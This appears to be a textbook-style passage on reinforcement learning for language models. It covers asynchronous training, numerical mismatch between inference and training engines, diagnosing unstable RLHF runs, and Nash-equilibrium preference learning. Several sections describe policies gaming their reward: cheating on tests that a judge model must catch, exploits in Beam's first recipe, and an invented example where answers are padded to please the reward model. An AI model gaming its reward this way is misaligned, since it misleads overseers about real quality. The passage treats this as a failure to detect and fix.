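*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SAO, a method that samples one answer per prompt instead of a group and trains on it as soon as it is ready. A critic supplies the baseline. The team pretrains the critic on a large dataset, updates it twice for each policy update, and freezes its attention layers, which had caused most of its instability. A simpler baseline, the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt, gave clearly worse results.

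SAO also changes the importance ratio. One long answer may contain tokens from several versions of the policy, and storing every version to recompute their probabilities would be impractical. SAO therefore divides each token's current probability by the one the inference engine recorded. It drops any token whose ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 for mathematics), including tokens that PPO's one-sided clipping would keep.

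Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with verifiable rewards, using 128 answers per batch for every method:

| Accuracy | Standard GRPO | GRPO with the same masking | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2% | 93.5% | 97.3% |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8% | 70.8% | 74.8% |
| HMMT November 2025 | 76.0% | 84.0% | 88.3% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8% | 70.0% | 74.0% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | – | 27.0% | 29.8% |

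Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so the scores in its column are from just before that. Most of the improvement over standard GRPO on the mathematics tests came from the masking, which also works with groups, and switching to single rollouts and a critic added about four points more. SAO was used in the agent training of GLM-5.2, which has 750 billion parameters. Response times vary much less in ordinary chat, so there is less waiting to remove and less reason to use a critic.

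### Beam's run on 10,500 GPUs

Reflection trained Beam asynchronously for four weeks and generated more than 100 million rollouts, or about 40 per second. At its largest, the system used 8,576 GPUs for inference and 1,920 for training. The rewards in this part of training came mostly from tests and other automatic checks.

The inference servers received new weights after every update, and unfinished rollouts continued under the new weights. The servers kept the old weights' cached attention states until the agent's next turn, then recomputed them. The software recorded which version of the policy generated each token.

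On average, the training engine used tokens generated five policy versions earlier. The largest source of staleness was the gap between rollouts in the same group. This supports Hou and colleagues' argument against groups, although Beam's training remained stable with them. Reflection limited the number of rollouts in progress because exceeding the servers' capacity increased delays without increasing output.

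The system discarded rollouts that exceeded the time limit for their type of task. This prevents slow rollouts from holding up the run, but it can bias the data if they succeed more or less often than fast ones.

The servers processed more new input tokens than they generated for much of the run, even with a cache hit rate above 94%, because agents kept resubmitting growing conversations. A separate judge model, with its own servers, looked for cheating in solutions that had passed their tests. If the judge failed to respond after several retries, the system could be set to fail the rollout so an unchecked solution earned no reward. A team using a slow generative reward model needs a similar service and a similar rule for missing scores.

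### Same weights, different probabilities

Even when both engines hold identical weights, they compute slightly different probabilities. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the result. In BF16, the 16-bit format common in training, $256 + 1$ rounds to 256, so $(256 + 1) + 1$ gives 256, while $256 + (1 + 1)$ gives 258. GPU programs, called kernels, usually keep more digits in intermediate sums, which makes the effect smaller. The two engines use different kernels, and even one kernel may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes.

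Small differences in token log-probabilities can add up over a long answer. If every token's log-probability differs by 0.002 in the same direction, the log-probability of a 1,000-token answer differs by 2 nats, which changes its probability by a factor of 7.4. If the directions are random, the total difference is typically 0.06 nats, or about 6%.

Measurements from Beam fall between these cases. Just after a restart, when both engines had the same weights, the KL divergence between them was 0.000087 nats per token. For small differences in log-probability, the divergence is about half the variance, so the typical difference per token was about 0.013. If these differences were independent, the two engines' probabilities for a 1,000-token answer would typically differ by a factor of 1.5, and for a 100,000-token agent session by a factor of about 65. The median divergence during asynchronous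 training was 0.00022, so roughly 40% of it was present before any staleness.

Mixture-of-experts models have larger mismatches because a tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token uses. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that extreme mismatches became more common as the training and inference engines chose different experts in more layers. Reflection, like the Rufus-Air team, reduced this problem by replaying expert choices during training. It also computed the most sensitive parts of the network in 32-bit precision, so the divergence after a restart remained despite both precautions.

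### What exactly matching kernels show

In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) built an inference engine that reproduces the training engine's probabilities bit for bit. It uses the same model code as the training engine, and kernels that always add numbers in the same order. The team compared it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs on mathematics problems.

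With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model and one update per batch, the vLLM run improved until about step 280. Its training reward then fell from 0.57 to 0.26, while the matched run reached 0.75. A 1.7-billion-parameter dense model showed the same pattern, and so did GRPO runs with other random seeds and a small Llama model. These experiments show that rounding differences alone can make training collapse. But kernels that add numbers in a fixed order are slower, so the team presents its engine mainly as a reference for testing other remedies.

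The GRPO runs also tested two common ways of getting the old policy's probabilities for the importance ratio, which are to recompute them in the training engine or to use the values the inference engine recorded. With exact matching, reward stayed around 0.93. With recomputed probabilities, it fell to about 0.40, partly recovered, and later dropped to nearly zero. With recorded probabilities, it fell to about 0.4 and stayed there.

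Recomputing hides the mismatch because every ratio starts at 1, even though a slightly different distribution produced the answer. Using the recorded values makes the denominator correct, but the gradient still improves the training engine's version of the policy, which may not improve the version that writes the answers. In a test on the first ten steps of another run, 17.3% of tokens changed probability in the opposite direction from their advantage, compared with none when the kernels were matched.

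Combining two corrections came close to the matched run. Both use the correction ratio, a token's old probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. The first multiplies each token's loss by this ratio, capped at a fixed value. The second discards a whole answer if its accumulated mismatch is too large. The thresholds were hard to choose without the matched run for comparison.

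### The case for smaller updates

*Beyond Precision* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), published three months earlier, treats the mismatch between the generation and training engines as an optimization problem. The team trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models on mathematics using RLOO with one update per batch, so none of the data was stale. In the 4-billion-parameter run, accuracy collapsed around step 300, just as the mismatch rose sharply. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ kept the mismatch low. A fixed rounding error would not respond to the learning rate in this way, so the team concludes that large, noisy updates push the weights into regions where rounding matters more.

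Training at a tenth of the learning rate is slow, so Zhang and colleagues lower the rate only when trouble is likely. In both models, the average answer suddenly grew to three or four times its previous length, around step 110 in the smaller model and step 90 in the larger. They prove that the worst-case error in the gradient grows with the square of answer length, so tripling the length raises the worst-case error ninefold. Their schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. The interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before the length jumped.

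This schedule prevented collapse and raised peak accuracy in both models. However, the factor of 1.8 comes from only these two models, and the smaller one eventually collapsed when the interval was 250 steps instead of 204.

The February and May results are compatible. Collapse seems to require both a difference between the engines and updates that amplify it, so removing either one can prevent it. Exact matching is the more complete remedy if a team can accept slower kernels. A lower learning rate avoids the slower kernels and also reduces other kinds of gradient noise, but it leaves the two engines slightly different.

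### Capping, masking and 16-bit formats

Corrections that change each token's weight have given mixed results. In the February runs, capping token weights at 2 prevented collapse, but dropping the tokens above that limit did not. Yu and colleagues' September study compared more methods on three mixture-of-experts models, with three runs each. They trained on grade-school mathematics and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks:

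| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0% | 35.8% | 68.3% |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5% | 35.5% | 68.7% |
| Token ratio capped at a fixed value | 31.4% | 36.0% | 69.1% |
| Tokens outside a fixed range dropped (IcePop) | 34.2% | 36.7% | 69.0% |
| Ratio capped for the whole answer | 32.3% | 36.0% | 69.0% |
| FP16 instead of BF16 | 31.0% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
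| Cap that depends on confidence (CIS) | 34.8% | 37.2% | 69.9% |

Yu and colleagues' own method, CIS, caps the ratio at $1 + \lambda(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability in the training engine. The cap is higher for unlikely tokens because the same difference in log-odds between the engines, $\varepsilon$, changes their ratio more. The ratio is exactly $p + (1-p)e^{\varepsilon}$, and the spread of $\varepsilon$ hardly depends on $p$, so CIS caps $e^{\varepsilon}$ at $1 + \lambda$ for every token, which gives the cap on the ratio. With their setting of $\lambda = 2.3$, the ratio is capped at 3.07 for a token with a probability of 0.1 and at 1.23 for one with a probability of 0.9.

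CIS had the highest average on all three models, but it led IcePop by less than a point each time, and random variation could account for much of that lead. A poorly chosen cap can lower accuracy by far more than that. A fixed cap of 1.13, which affected about as many tokens as CIS, reduced the first model's accuracy to 8.9%, well below its score before training.

FP16 keeps three more binary digits than BF16, so its rounding errors are about an eighth as large. An earlier paper recommended FP16 as a remedy for mismatch, but here it barely helped. An FP16 run also collapsed in the February study, and the learning-rate schedule stabilized it. Finer rounding seems useful alongside other measures but unreliable on its own.

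### Separating rounding from staleness

An asynchronous run has both rounding differences and stale weights, and a correction that handles one may fail with the other. Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, separate them with one extra pass through the training engine, using the weights that wrote the answer:

$$\log \frac{\pi_{\text{train, new}}}{\pi_{\text{inference, old}}} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\text{train, new}}}{\pi_{\text{train, old}}}}_{\text{staleness}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\text{train, old}}}{\pi_{\text{inference, old}}}}_{\text{rounding}}.$$

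They trained small Qwen models on Countdown puzzles for 40 steps. In one setting, the inference engine stored its weights in an 8-bit format, which exaggerates rounding. In the other, it kept the initial weights for the whole run. Accuracy for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2%, was:

| | 8-bit inference | Stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| No mismatch, for comparison | 46.5% | 46.5% |
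| Policy gradient without correction | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| PPO, clipping relative to the latest policy | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| Capped importance weights | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Capped weights with centering | 46.0% | 32.0% |

The gradient of a token's log-probability averages zero when the samples come from the current policy. A mismatch between the sampling policy and the current policy makes this average nonzero, and score centering subtracts it. This correction is enough for the mismatch from rounding, which stayed at about 0.02 nats per token throughout the 8-bit runs. Staleness is harder to correct because each biased update moves the policy further from the one that generated the answers, which makes the next update more biased.

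Importance weights can interrupt this cycle until the effective sample size drops below about half the batch, so Li and colleagues copy the new model weights to the inference engine at that point. With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, their full method reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for training without mismatch. Without the copying, two of three runs fell below the starting model's accuracy.

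PPO's clipping limits the effect of stale answers only if the probability ratio compares the current policy with the one that generated them. Code that resets the ratio to 1 at the start of each batch removes that protection.

The effect of the learning rate also depended on how long the weights stayed stale. Li and colleagues found that halving the rate and doubling the number of steps led to about the same drift. This agrees with *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which reports that training becomes unstable when the learning rate multiplied by the interval between weight copies exceeds a constant. Doubling that interval would then require about half the learning rate.

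Li and colleagues described rounding as roughly constant in the October study, but in the February study the mismatch grew even though the weights were always up to date. The length of the runs may explain the conflict, since the October runs stopped after 40 steps and the February runs were stable until about step 300.

### Applying this to preference rewards

Apart from Noukhovitch and colleagues' experiments, the training results here come almost entirely from verifiable rewards. The rounding differences should also occur when training on human feedback, since the type of reward doesn't change how the two engines compute token probabilities. Their effect is probably smaller for chat because the answers are shorter. Under Zhang and colleagues' bound, the worst-case error for a 500-token answer is 1/64 of that for a 4,000-token solution.

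Preference training usually includes a KL penalty, which limits the policy's drift from the reference model and steadied some of the asynchronous runs described earlier. But the mismatch between the inference and training engines can distort this penalty. If the policy's log-probabilities come from the inference engine and the reference model's from the training engine, a consistent gap of 0.002 nats per token adds 2 nats to the measured divergence of a 1,000-token answer. Computing both in the training engine avoids this.

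For short chat answers, a reasonable starting point is to cap the importance weights and either share the GPUs between the generation and training engines or let generation run one batch ahead. Larger mixture-of-experts models also need expert replay. Exactly matched kernels are most useful for a short comparison run to check whether a mismatch between the engines caused training on a learned reward to go wrong.

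## Recognizing and repairing an unstable run

Most faults in RLHF, including a mismatch between the two engines, can go unnoticed for hundreds of steps. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of training operations that a run can continue without producing dependable improvements. To catch a fault early, a team has to log more than the reward and the loss.

### What to log

The numbers in this table come from Lambert, in *Lecture 4*, who presents them as illustrative.

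| Quantity | Normal | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward: mean, and spread within each prompt | Mean rises steadily | Mean spikes or oscillates; spread nears zero |
| Held-out quality | Rises, then levels off | Falls while reward rises |
| KL from the reference | Rises gradually to 2–5 | Above 10, or flat at 0 |
| Entropy | Falls slowly | Crashes toward 0, or climbs fast |
| Answer length | Stable or slightly rising | Keeps climbing or shrinking |
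| Truncation rate | Low and stable | Rises |
| Clip fraction (share of tokens clipped) | 5–30% | 0%, or above 50% |
| Gradient norm (the gradient's overall size) | Steady | Spikes |
| Critic error | Falls | Flat or rising |
| Samples read by people | Varied and coherent | Padding, loops, stock phrases |

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At one position it is $H = -\sum_v \pi(v)\log \pi(v)$, and training software logs the average over positions. Entropy at a position is zero if one token has all the probability and 0.69 nats if two tokens split it equally.

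Thresholds for metrics such as KL and clip fraction transfer poorly between teams. Some software reports KL per token and some per answer, and for 500-token answers the two differ by a factor of 500. A clip fraction of 0% is normal with one update per batch. It is safer to record each metric's usual range on a good run with the same code, then use that range to set limits before the next run.

Verma (2026) reports in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* that most failed runs show warning signs 30 to 100 steps before the reward curve visibly breaks. This lead time comes from one practitioner's experience with small models and verifiable rewards, so it may not hold in other settings.

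### Reward rises while held-out quality falls

When Zheng and colleagues ran ordinary PPO on a learned reward with a 7-billion-parameter model, the loss converged and the reward rose, but neither people nor GPT-4 judged the answers better. Meanwhile, KL divergence from the reference model grew, answers became longer, and the policy assigned higher probability to its own text. The distribution of reward scores also developed a long tail, which is visible in a histogram but not in an average.

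The usual cause is overoptimization, but a broken evaluation produces the same two curves. In one case Verma describes, training and evaluation used different chat templates, which led to frequent format errors during evaluation but none during training. Running the starting model with both templates reveals this problem.

If the evaluation is sound, people can do a blind comparison of the current policy's highest-scoring answers and answers from an earlier checkpoint. If they prefer the earlier answers even though the reward model scores them lower, the problem is in the reward. Collecting new comparisons on the policy's latest answers addresses the cause, while increasing $\beta$ or stopping earlier only limits the damage. Beam's first recipe collapsed in this way, and better judges and fixes for specific exploits solved the problem.

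### Entropy collapse and loss of variety

When entropy collapses, answers to the same prompt become nearly identical, so their rewards do too, and the policy has nothing left to compare. The mechanism is visible in a first-order approximation. If an update changes the logits (the scores that the network turns into probabilities) by $\Delta z$, then

$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}_{v \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(v),\, \Delta z(v)\big).$$

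Raising the logits of tokens that are already likely, or lowering those of unlikely ones, therefore reduces entropy.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured how this relates to performance. They trained 11 open models from four families with three algorithms, verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual gain. Performance $R$ followed

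$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

The formula gives a ceiling of $b - a$ at zero entropy, which more training cannot raise. The two percentages also fit the formula well if entropy starts near 0.35 nats.

Higher entropy is not necessarily better. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, tested six algorithms on Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, again with verifiable rewards, and found that entropy did not predict which would score best. One algorithm drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 77.2% for the best. Each configuration ran only once, so small differences between algorithms mean little.

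Average entropy can fall simply because more answers succeed, since failed answers had higher entropy in all 12 trained models. Suppose successful answers average 0.2 nats per token and failed ones 0.5. If the success rate rises from 30% to 70%, average entropy falls from 0.41 to 0.29, although neither kind of answer has become less varied.

A better test is to log entropy separately for high- and low-scoring answers and count how many different good answers the policy gives. Yu and colleagues sort correct solutions by strategy and take the exponential of the entropy over strategies. The result is 4 when four strategies are equally common, but about 1.2 when one is used 97% of the time and the other three 1% each. By this measure, every trained model they could assess had lost some variety.

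The obvious repair, an entropy bonus, has a poor record. In Zheng and colleagues' PPO runs it was fragile, and even when well tuned it had no clear advantage over a KL penalty. In Verma's 4-billion-parameter search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 in 250 steps without a bonus. A small bonus didn't stop the fall, and a large one made the output incoherent. A constant bonus coefficient is hard to set because the pressure on entropy changes during training. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes an adaptive version that changes the coefficient to keep entropy above a threshold, such as its value before training.

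Changing the clipping limits is another option. PPO's upper limit keeps the probability of an unlikely but good token from rising quickly, while its lower limit keeps the probability of a disfavoured token from falling quickly. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) confirmed that both limits shift entropy even when the rewards are random, so entropy can change without the policy learning anything. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 delayed the collapse in Verma's runs but did not prevent it.

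Cui and colleagues instead act on the few tokens with the largest covariance. Clip-Cov drops their gradients, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them. verl's *Recipe* page for these methods reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% at 7 billion parameters and 6.4% at 32 billion. Verma credits Clip-Cov with holding the search agent's entropy between about 0.64 and 0.73. But entropy also stayed up in a comparison run without Clip-Cov, where accuracy fluctuated, so it is unclear how much Clip-Cov contributed.

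For preference training, a KL penalty is the better first repair. Checking the penalty's coefficient $\beta$ against the spread of the reward scores is also worthwhile, because if the optimal policy lacks variety, changing the clipping won't fix it.

### Answers that keep growing or shrinking

Average answer length can rise for several reasons, and splitting the answers by advantage helps to distinguish them. If mostly below-average answers are growing, the likely cause is a loss that averages over the tokens in each answer. If the highest-scoring answers to each prompt are also the longest, the reward model probably favours length. Rescoring some of those answers with the padding removed tests this.

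Verma blames averaging the loss over tokens for answers getting longer during training, and recommends averaging it per answer or using Dr. GRPO instead. Of these two, only Dr. GRPO avoids the bias toward long incorrect answers.

If answers get shorter during training, the cause is probably a critic whose value predictions rise with token position, which pretraining the critic can fix. In a run without a critic, the cause is probably that the loss is averaged over the tokens within each answer.

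Runaway answer length can make a run unrecoverable. Yu and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter Clip-Cov model solved 60.8% of the mathematics problems at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Over the same period, answers grew to the token limit, and the share containing a final boxed answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Almost every attempt then received zero reward, which left no reward differences to learn from, and accuracy never recovered. The repair meant to protect entropy could not help because most updates no longer triggered it. An alarm on the truncation rate might have caught the failure while some answers still finished.

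### When all answers to a prompt score alike

A flat reward curve with a near-zero spread of scores within each prompt points to vanishing gradients. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that for rewards between −1 and 1, the expected gradient for a prompt satisfies

$$\|\nabla J\| \le 6\,L\,g\,\sigma^{2/3},$$

where $L$ is the answer length, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward, and $g$ bounds how strongly the logits respond to the weights. A thousandfold drop in $\sigma$ lowers the bound a hundredfold, even if every answer is bad. PPO has the same problem. The Adam optimizer doesn't fix it, because Adam rescales the gradient of the whole batch and the affected prompts still contribute almost nothing.

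The experiments used GPT-2 and T5, both long obsolete, and mostly automatic text metrics as rewards. Three of the seven datasets contained many prompts for which the model's outputs received low, nearly identical rewards. Raising the learning rate, changing the sampling temperature and adding an entropy bonus were inadequate. A short stage of supervised training before reinforcement learning worked better. On some datasets, after supervised training on demonstrations for 1% of the prompts, reinforcement learning reached 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

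Reading a few groups of answers shows which repair to use:

- If the answers are nearly identical, the policy has lost variety, and the repairs for entropy apply.
- If they differ but all fail, the prompts are too hard, and the policy needs demonstrations or easier prompts.
- If they all succeed, the prompts have nothing left to teach and can go.
- If people see clear differences in quality that the scores miss, the reward model needs new training data.

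With a learned reward, GRPO can hide this failure because it divides by the spread of rewards within each group. When that spread is tiny, the division amplifies scoring noise until the gradient norm looks normal. Logging the spread before normalization can reveal the problem.

### Sudden divergence

In an unstable run, the gradient norm and KL can jump within a few steps, and the loss may become NaN (an undefined number). Restarting from the last good checkpoint with the same batches narrows down the cause. If the jump recurs at the same batch, it probably contains an extreme reward or a malformed answer. If the jump recurs at a different point, the step size or the numerical mismatch between engines is more likely to be the cause, and halving the learning rate is a quick test. A KL penalty in the wrong place can also drive the policy away from the reference.

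Failure in the first few updates suggests a configuration error. Verma reports a gradient norm of about a million and a NaN loss on the first step after using GRPO's clip range of 0.2 with GSPO. GSPO needs a range of about 0.0003 to 0.0004. All policy probability ratios equal 1 before the first update, so the wide range could have caused this failure only if the step contained several updates.

In another of Verma's cases, training looked stable for about 80 steps and then collapsed. The learning rate had stayed at its peak while entropy fell. Gradually lowering the rate fixed the problem, which agrees with the learning-rate experiments on engine mismatch.

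### Slow loss of other skills

A model can lose skills unrelated to its RLHF training without any change in the training curves, so only tests of those skills reveal the loss. Zheng and colleagues tested their Chinese model on about 13,000 multiple-choice questions in 52 subjects and found that PPO had lowered its score. Adding a pretraining loss to the updates removed much of the decline.

A small KL on the training prompts is weak evidence that the model hasn't drifted on others, because the penalty applies only to the training prompts. Measuring KL on other requests as well, such as coding or translation, can reveal this drift. For agents, it also helps to read the samples. If the model has begun to recite retrieved passages, Verma attributes this to a loss that includes tool output, and the repair is to correct the loss mask. If the mask is already correct, the next step is to try a broader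 mix of prompts or a pretraining loss.

### A worked diagnosis

The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a chat model with RLOO and a scalar reward model. At each checkpoint, people compare the model's answers to 500 prompts with the starting model's answers.

| Step | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Human win rate | 58% | 62% | 60% | 52% |
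| KL per answer (nats) | 6 | 13 | 24 | 41 |
| Entropy (nats per token) | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Mean length (tokens) | 330 | 360 | 490 | 720 |
| Truncated answers | 1% | 1% | 3% | 14% |
| Spread of scores within a prompt | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient norm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Sudden divergence is unlikely because the gradient norm stayed steady, and the spread of scores rules out vanishing gradients. Each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the drop from 62% to 60% could be chance, but the drop to 52% almost certainly isn't. KL per answer tripled between steps 200 and 400, but KL per token rose only from 0.036 to 0.057, so most of the increase came from longer answers.

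The clearest early sign is answer length, which rose by 36% between steps 200 and 300 while the win rate barely moved. The team finds that the longest answers to each prompt now score highest, and that many of them end with a summary of the answer. Deleting the summaries lowers the reward by 0.5 on average, but people prefer the shorter versions 64% of the time, so the reward model is giving higher scores for padding.

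The team returns to the checkpoint from step 200, before the length began to climb. It adds the trimmed and untrimmed pairs to the preference data, retrains the reward model, and subtracts a small length penalty from the reward. Entropy needs a separate repair only if it keeps falling after the padding is gone.

### When to stop and which checkpoint to keep

A run should stop when held-out quality has fallen by more than its margin of error, or has stayed flat over several evaluations while KL keeps growing. After a collapse, training should restart from a checkpoint saved before the first warning sign, which may have appeared well before the reward dropped. The optimizer's running averages should be restored from the same checkpoint, because later averages can still carry the effect of a bad gradient.

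The team must also change something before restarting the run. If people disagree with the reward model about which answers are better, the team should change the reward, because the same reward will probably lead the policy back to the same exploit. If people agree with the reward model but the updates are unstable, the team should adjust the learning rate, clipping or numerical settings.

An earlier checkpoint is often better than the final one, since true quality can peak while the reward is still rising. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the best results should come before collapse. Other skills may also have declined by the end of training.

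Small evaluations make the choice of checkpoint unreliable. Verma first compared checkpoints on about 36 questions per dataset, where the 95% margin of error is about 16 points, compared with 4.4 points for 500 questions. One checkpoint's score on trivia questions dropped from 66.7% to 55.6% on the larger set. Some drop is expected, because picking the highest of several noisy scores favours lucky ones. With ten equally good checkpoints and independent errors, the winner of a 36-question test would look about 13 points better than it is. Larger evaluations can still disagree, and two of Verma's 500-question evaluations scored the same model at 30.8% and 23.1% on average. Every checkpoint needs the same prompts, template and grading, and the winner needs a second test on fresh prompts.

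Software offers limited help with choosing a checkpoint. Zhang and colleagues compared 14 frameworks and list tools for deciding which version to accept in five of them, and tools for auditing harmful changes in none. A team also has to keep enough checkpoints to choose from. After a full disk crashed a run, Verma advises keeping only the last two checkpoints on the training disk and copying checkpoints to separate storage. Without those copies, the best checkpoint may be deleted before anyone identifies it.

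## Learning from pairwise preferences and whole conversations

Collecting more comparisons can correct a reward model's mistakes, but some preferences don't fit any set of scores. Others depend on what happens later in the conversation, which a score for a single reply leaves out.

### When no score fits

Zeng and colleagues describe three people who each rank three answers consistently. From best to worst, one ranks them C, A, B; another B, C, A; and the third A, B, C. The majority preferences form a cycle, since two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) notes that each answer in a cycle can even beat the next every time.

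Suppose two-thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. To match these preferences, a reward model would need $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$, which is impossible. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of each comparison are a difference in scores, so the three must sum to zero around the loop. Here each is $\log 2$, and they sum to 2.08. With equal numbers of labels for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. If nobody compared A with C, the fit would put A above B and B above C by 0.69 each, and would predict that 80% of people prefer A to C, when only 33% do.

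### An equilibrium instead of a maximum

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model that reads two answers and estimates $P(y \succ y')$, the chance that a person prefers $y$. They then look for the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

This is a game between two policies, and the one whose answer is preferred wins. At the Nash equilibrium, both play $\pi^*$ and neither can win more often by changing alone, so no opponent beats $\pi^*$ more than half the time. In the example, the equilibrium gives each answer a third of the time. Against A, this mixture wins with probability $(1/2 + 1/3 + 2/3)/3 = 1/2$, and likewise against B and C. Any single answer loses to one of the others two thirds of the time.

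With a KL penalty of strength $\tau$, the equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*)/\tau}.$$

This is the closed form for ordinary RLHF with the reward replaced by the answer's win rate against the policy itself.

The two approaches can give very different results when the population is almost evenly divided. Suppose 35% of people rank the answers A, B, C and the other two groups make up 32.5% each. Suppose also that the reference model gives all three answers equally often and that people label each pair the same number of times.

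| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward, $\beta = 0.02$ | 82% | 15% | 3% |
| Nash equilibrium, no penalty | 35% | 30% | 35% |

The reward-trained policy usually answers A, although 65% of people prefer C to A. Small changes in the group sizes would make it usually give a different answer, but would barely change the equilibrium. Munos and colleagues give a similar example to support their approach.

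The mixture gives each person their last choice about a third of the time. If the prompt showed who was asking, the policy could give each person their favourite, and there would be no cycle to resolve. When a reward model does fit the preferences, seeking the equilibrium loses nothing, because the equilibrium is then the policy with the highest reward (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

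### Training a policy against itself

Always switching to the reply that beats the current one doesn't work, because the policy would go from A to C to B and back to A. Self-play methods take smaller steps. Swamy and colleagues prove that one policy playing against itself is enough, since the game is symmetric. Their method, SPO, sets each sample's reward to the share of other samples it beats. The average of the policies produced during training approaches the equilibrium, but the latest policy may keep circling it.

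For a language model, storing and sampling from hundreds of old policies is impractical. Munos and colleagues therefore designed Nash-MD, whose latest policy converges. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference model, and the policy-gradient weight for an answer is

$$P(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} - \tau \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $y'$ is the opponent's answer and ½ serves as a baseline that needs no critic.

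Two later methods replace the policy gradient with a regression. SPPO, which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, introduced, fits

$$\log \frac{\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} \approx \eta\Big(P(y \succ \pi_t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big),$$

where $\eta$ sets the step size. An answer that wins 80% of its comparisons should gain $0.3\eta$ in log-probability. INPO, from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoids estimating each answer's win rate. It trains directly on pairs of winning and losing answers, and keeps the new policy close to both the current one and the reference model.

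| | Opponent | Penalty toward the reference | What converges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Current policy | No | Average policy |
| SPPO | Current policy | No | Average policy |
| Nash-MD | Blend of current policy and reference | Yes | Latest policy, error of order $1/T$ |
| INPO | Current policy | Yes | Latest policy, error of order $1/T$ |

($T$ is the number of updates, and the errors are KL divergences from the equilibrium.)

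These guarantees provide little information about a real run. Nash-MD's bound is $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$, or about 40 nats for $\tau = 0.02$ and 500 updates. The proof also assumes exact win rates and a policy that can represent any distribution over answers.

Like ordinary RLHF, self-play gives each answer a single score in each round, but that score is the answer's win rate against the current policy, so it changes as the policy does. Swamy and colleagues accept that training with a reward model updated often enough on fresh answers might therefore reach the equilibrium on average. But in their test with three options, a continually updated reward model usually led the policy to choose a single option, while SPO came close to the right mixture. This may be because the reward model was trained on a buffer that included older samples.

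### Do these methods beat reward models?

Munos and colleagues compared 12 versions of Nash learning with one RLHF model on summarization, using the language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. The best version beat RLHF 59.8% of the time. Plain self-play won 48.9%, and training against the fixed starting model won 14.8%. Five of the 12 versions won more than half their comparisons with RLHF, two of them by a percentage point or less. The team says the experiment was not meant to show that either approach is better.

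SPPO and INPO report larger gains on chat benchmarks with AI judges. SPPO raised an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to a length-adjusted win rate of 38.8% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, and INPO reached 42.6% from a different fine-tuned version of Llama 3. Two things could explain these gains even if the data contained no preference cycles. Both methods collect fresh comparisons on the policy's own answers, which also helps methods that assume Bradley–Terry preferences. Pairwise models may also judge more accurately. Zhang and colleagues cite accuracies of about 70% for Bradley–Terry reward models and clearly higher ones for preference models.

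Some of these methods also depart from their theory in practice. *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2025) observes that the practical version of Direct Nash Optimization is in effect DPO repeated on new data. Wu and colleagues add that the Direct Nash Optimization experiments used GPT-4 to write some of the training answers and to score the others.

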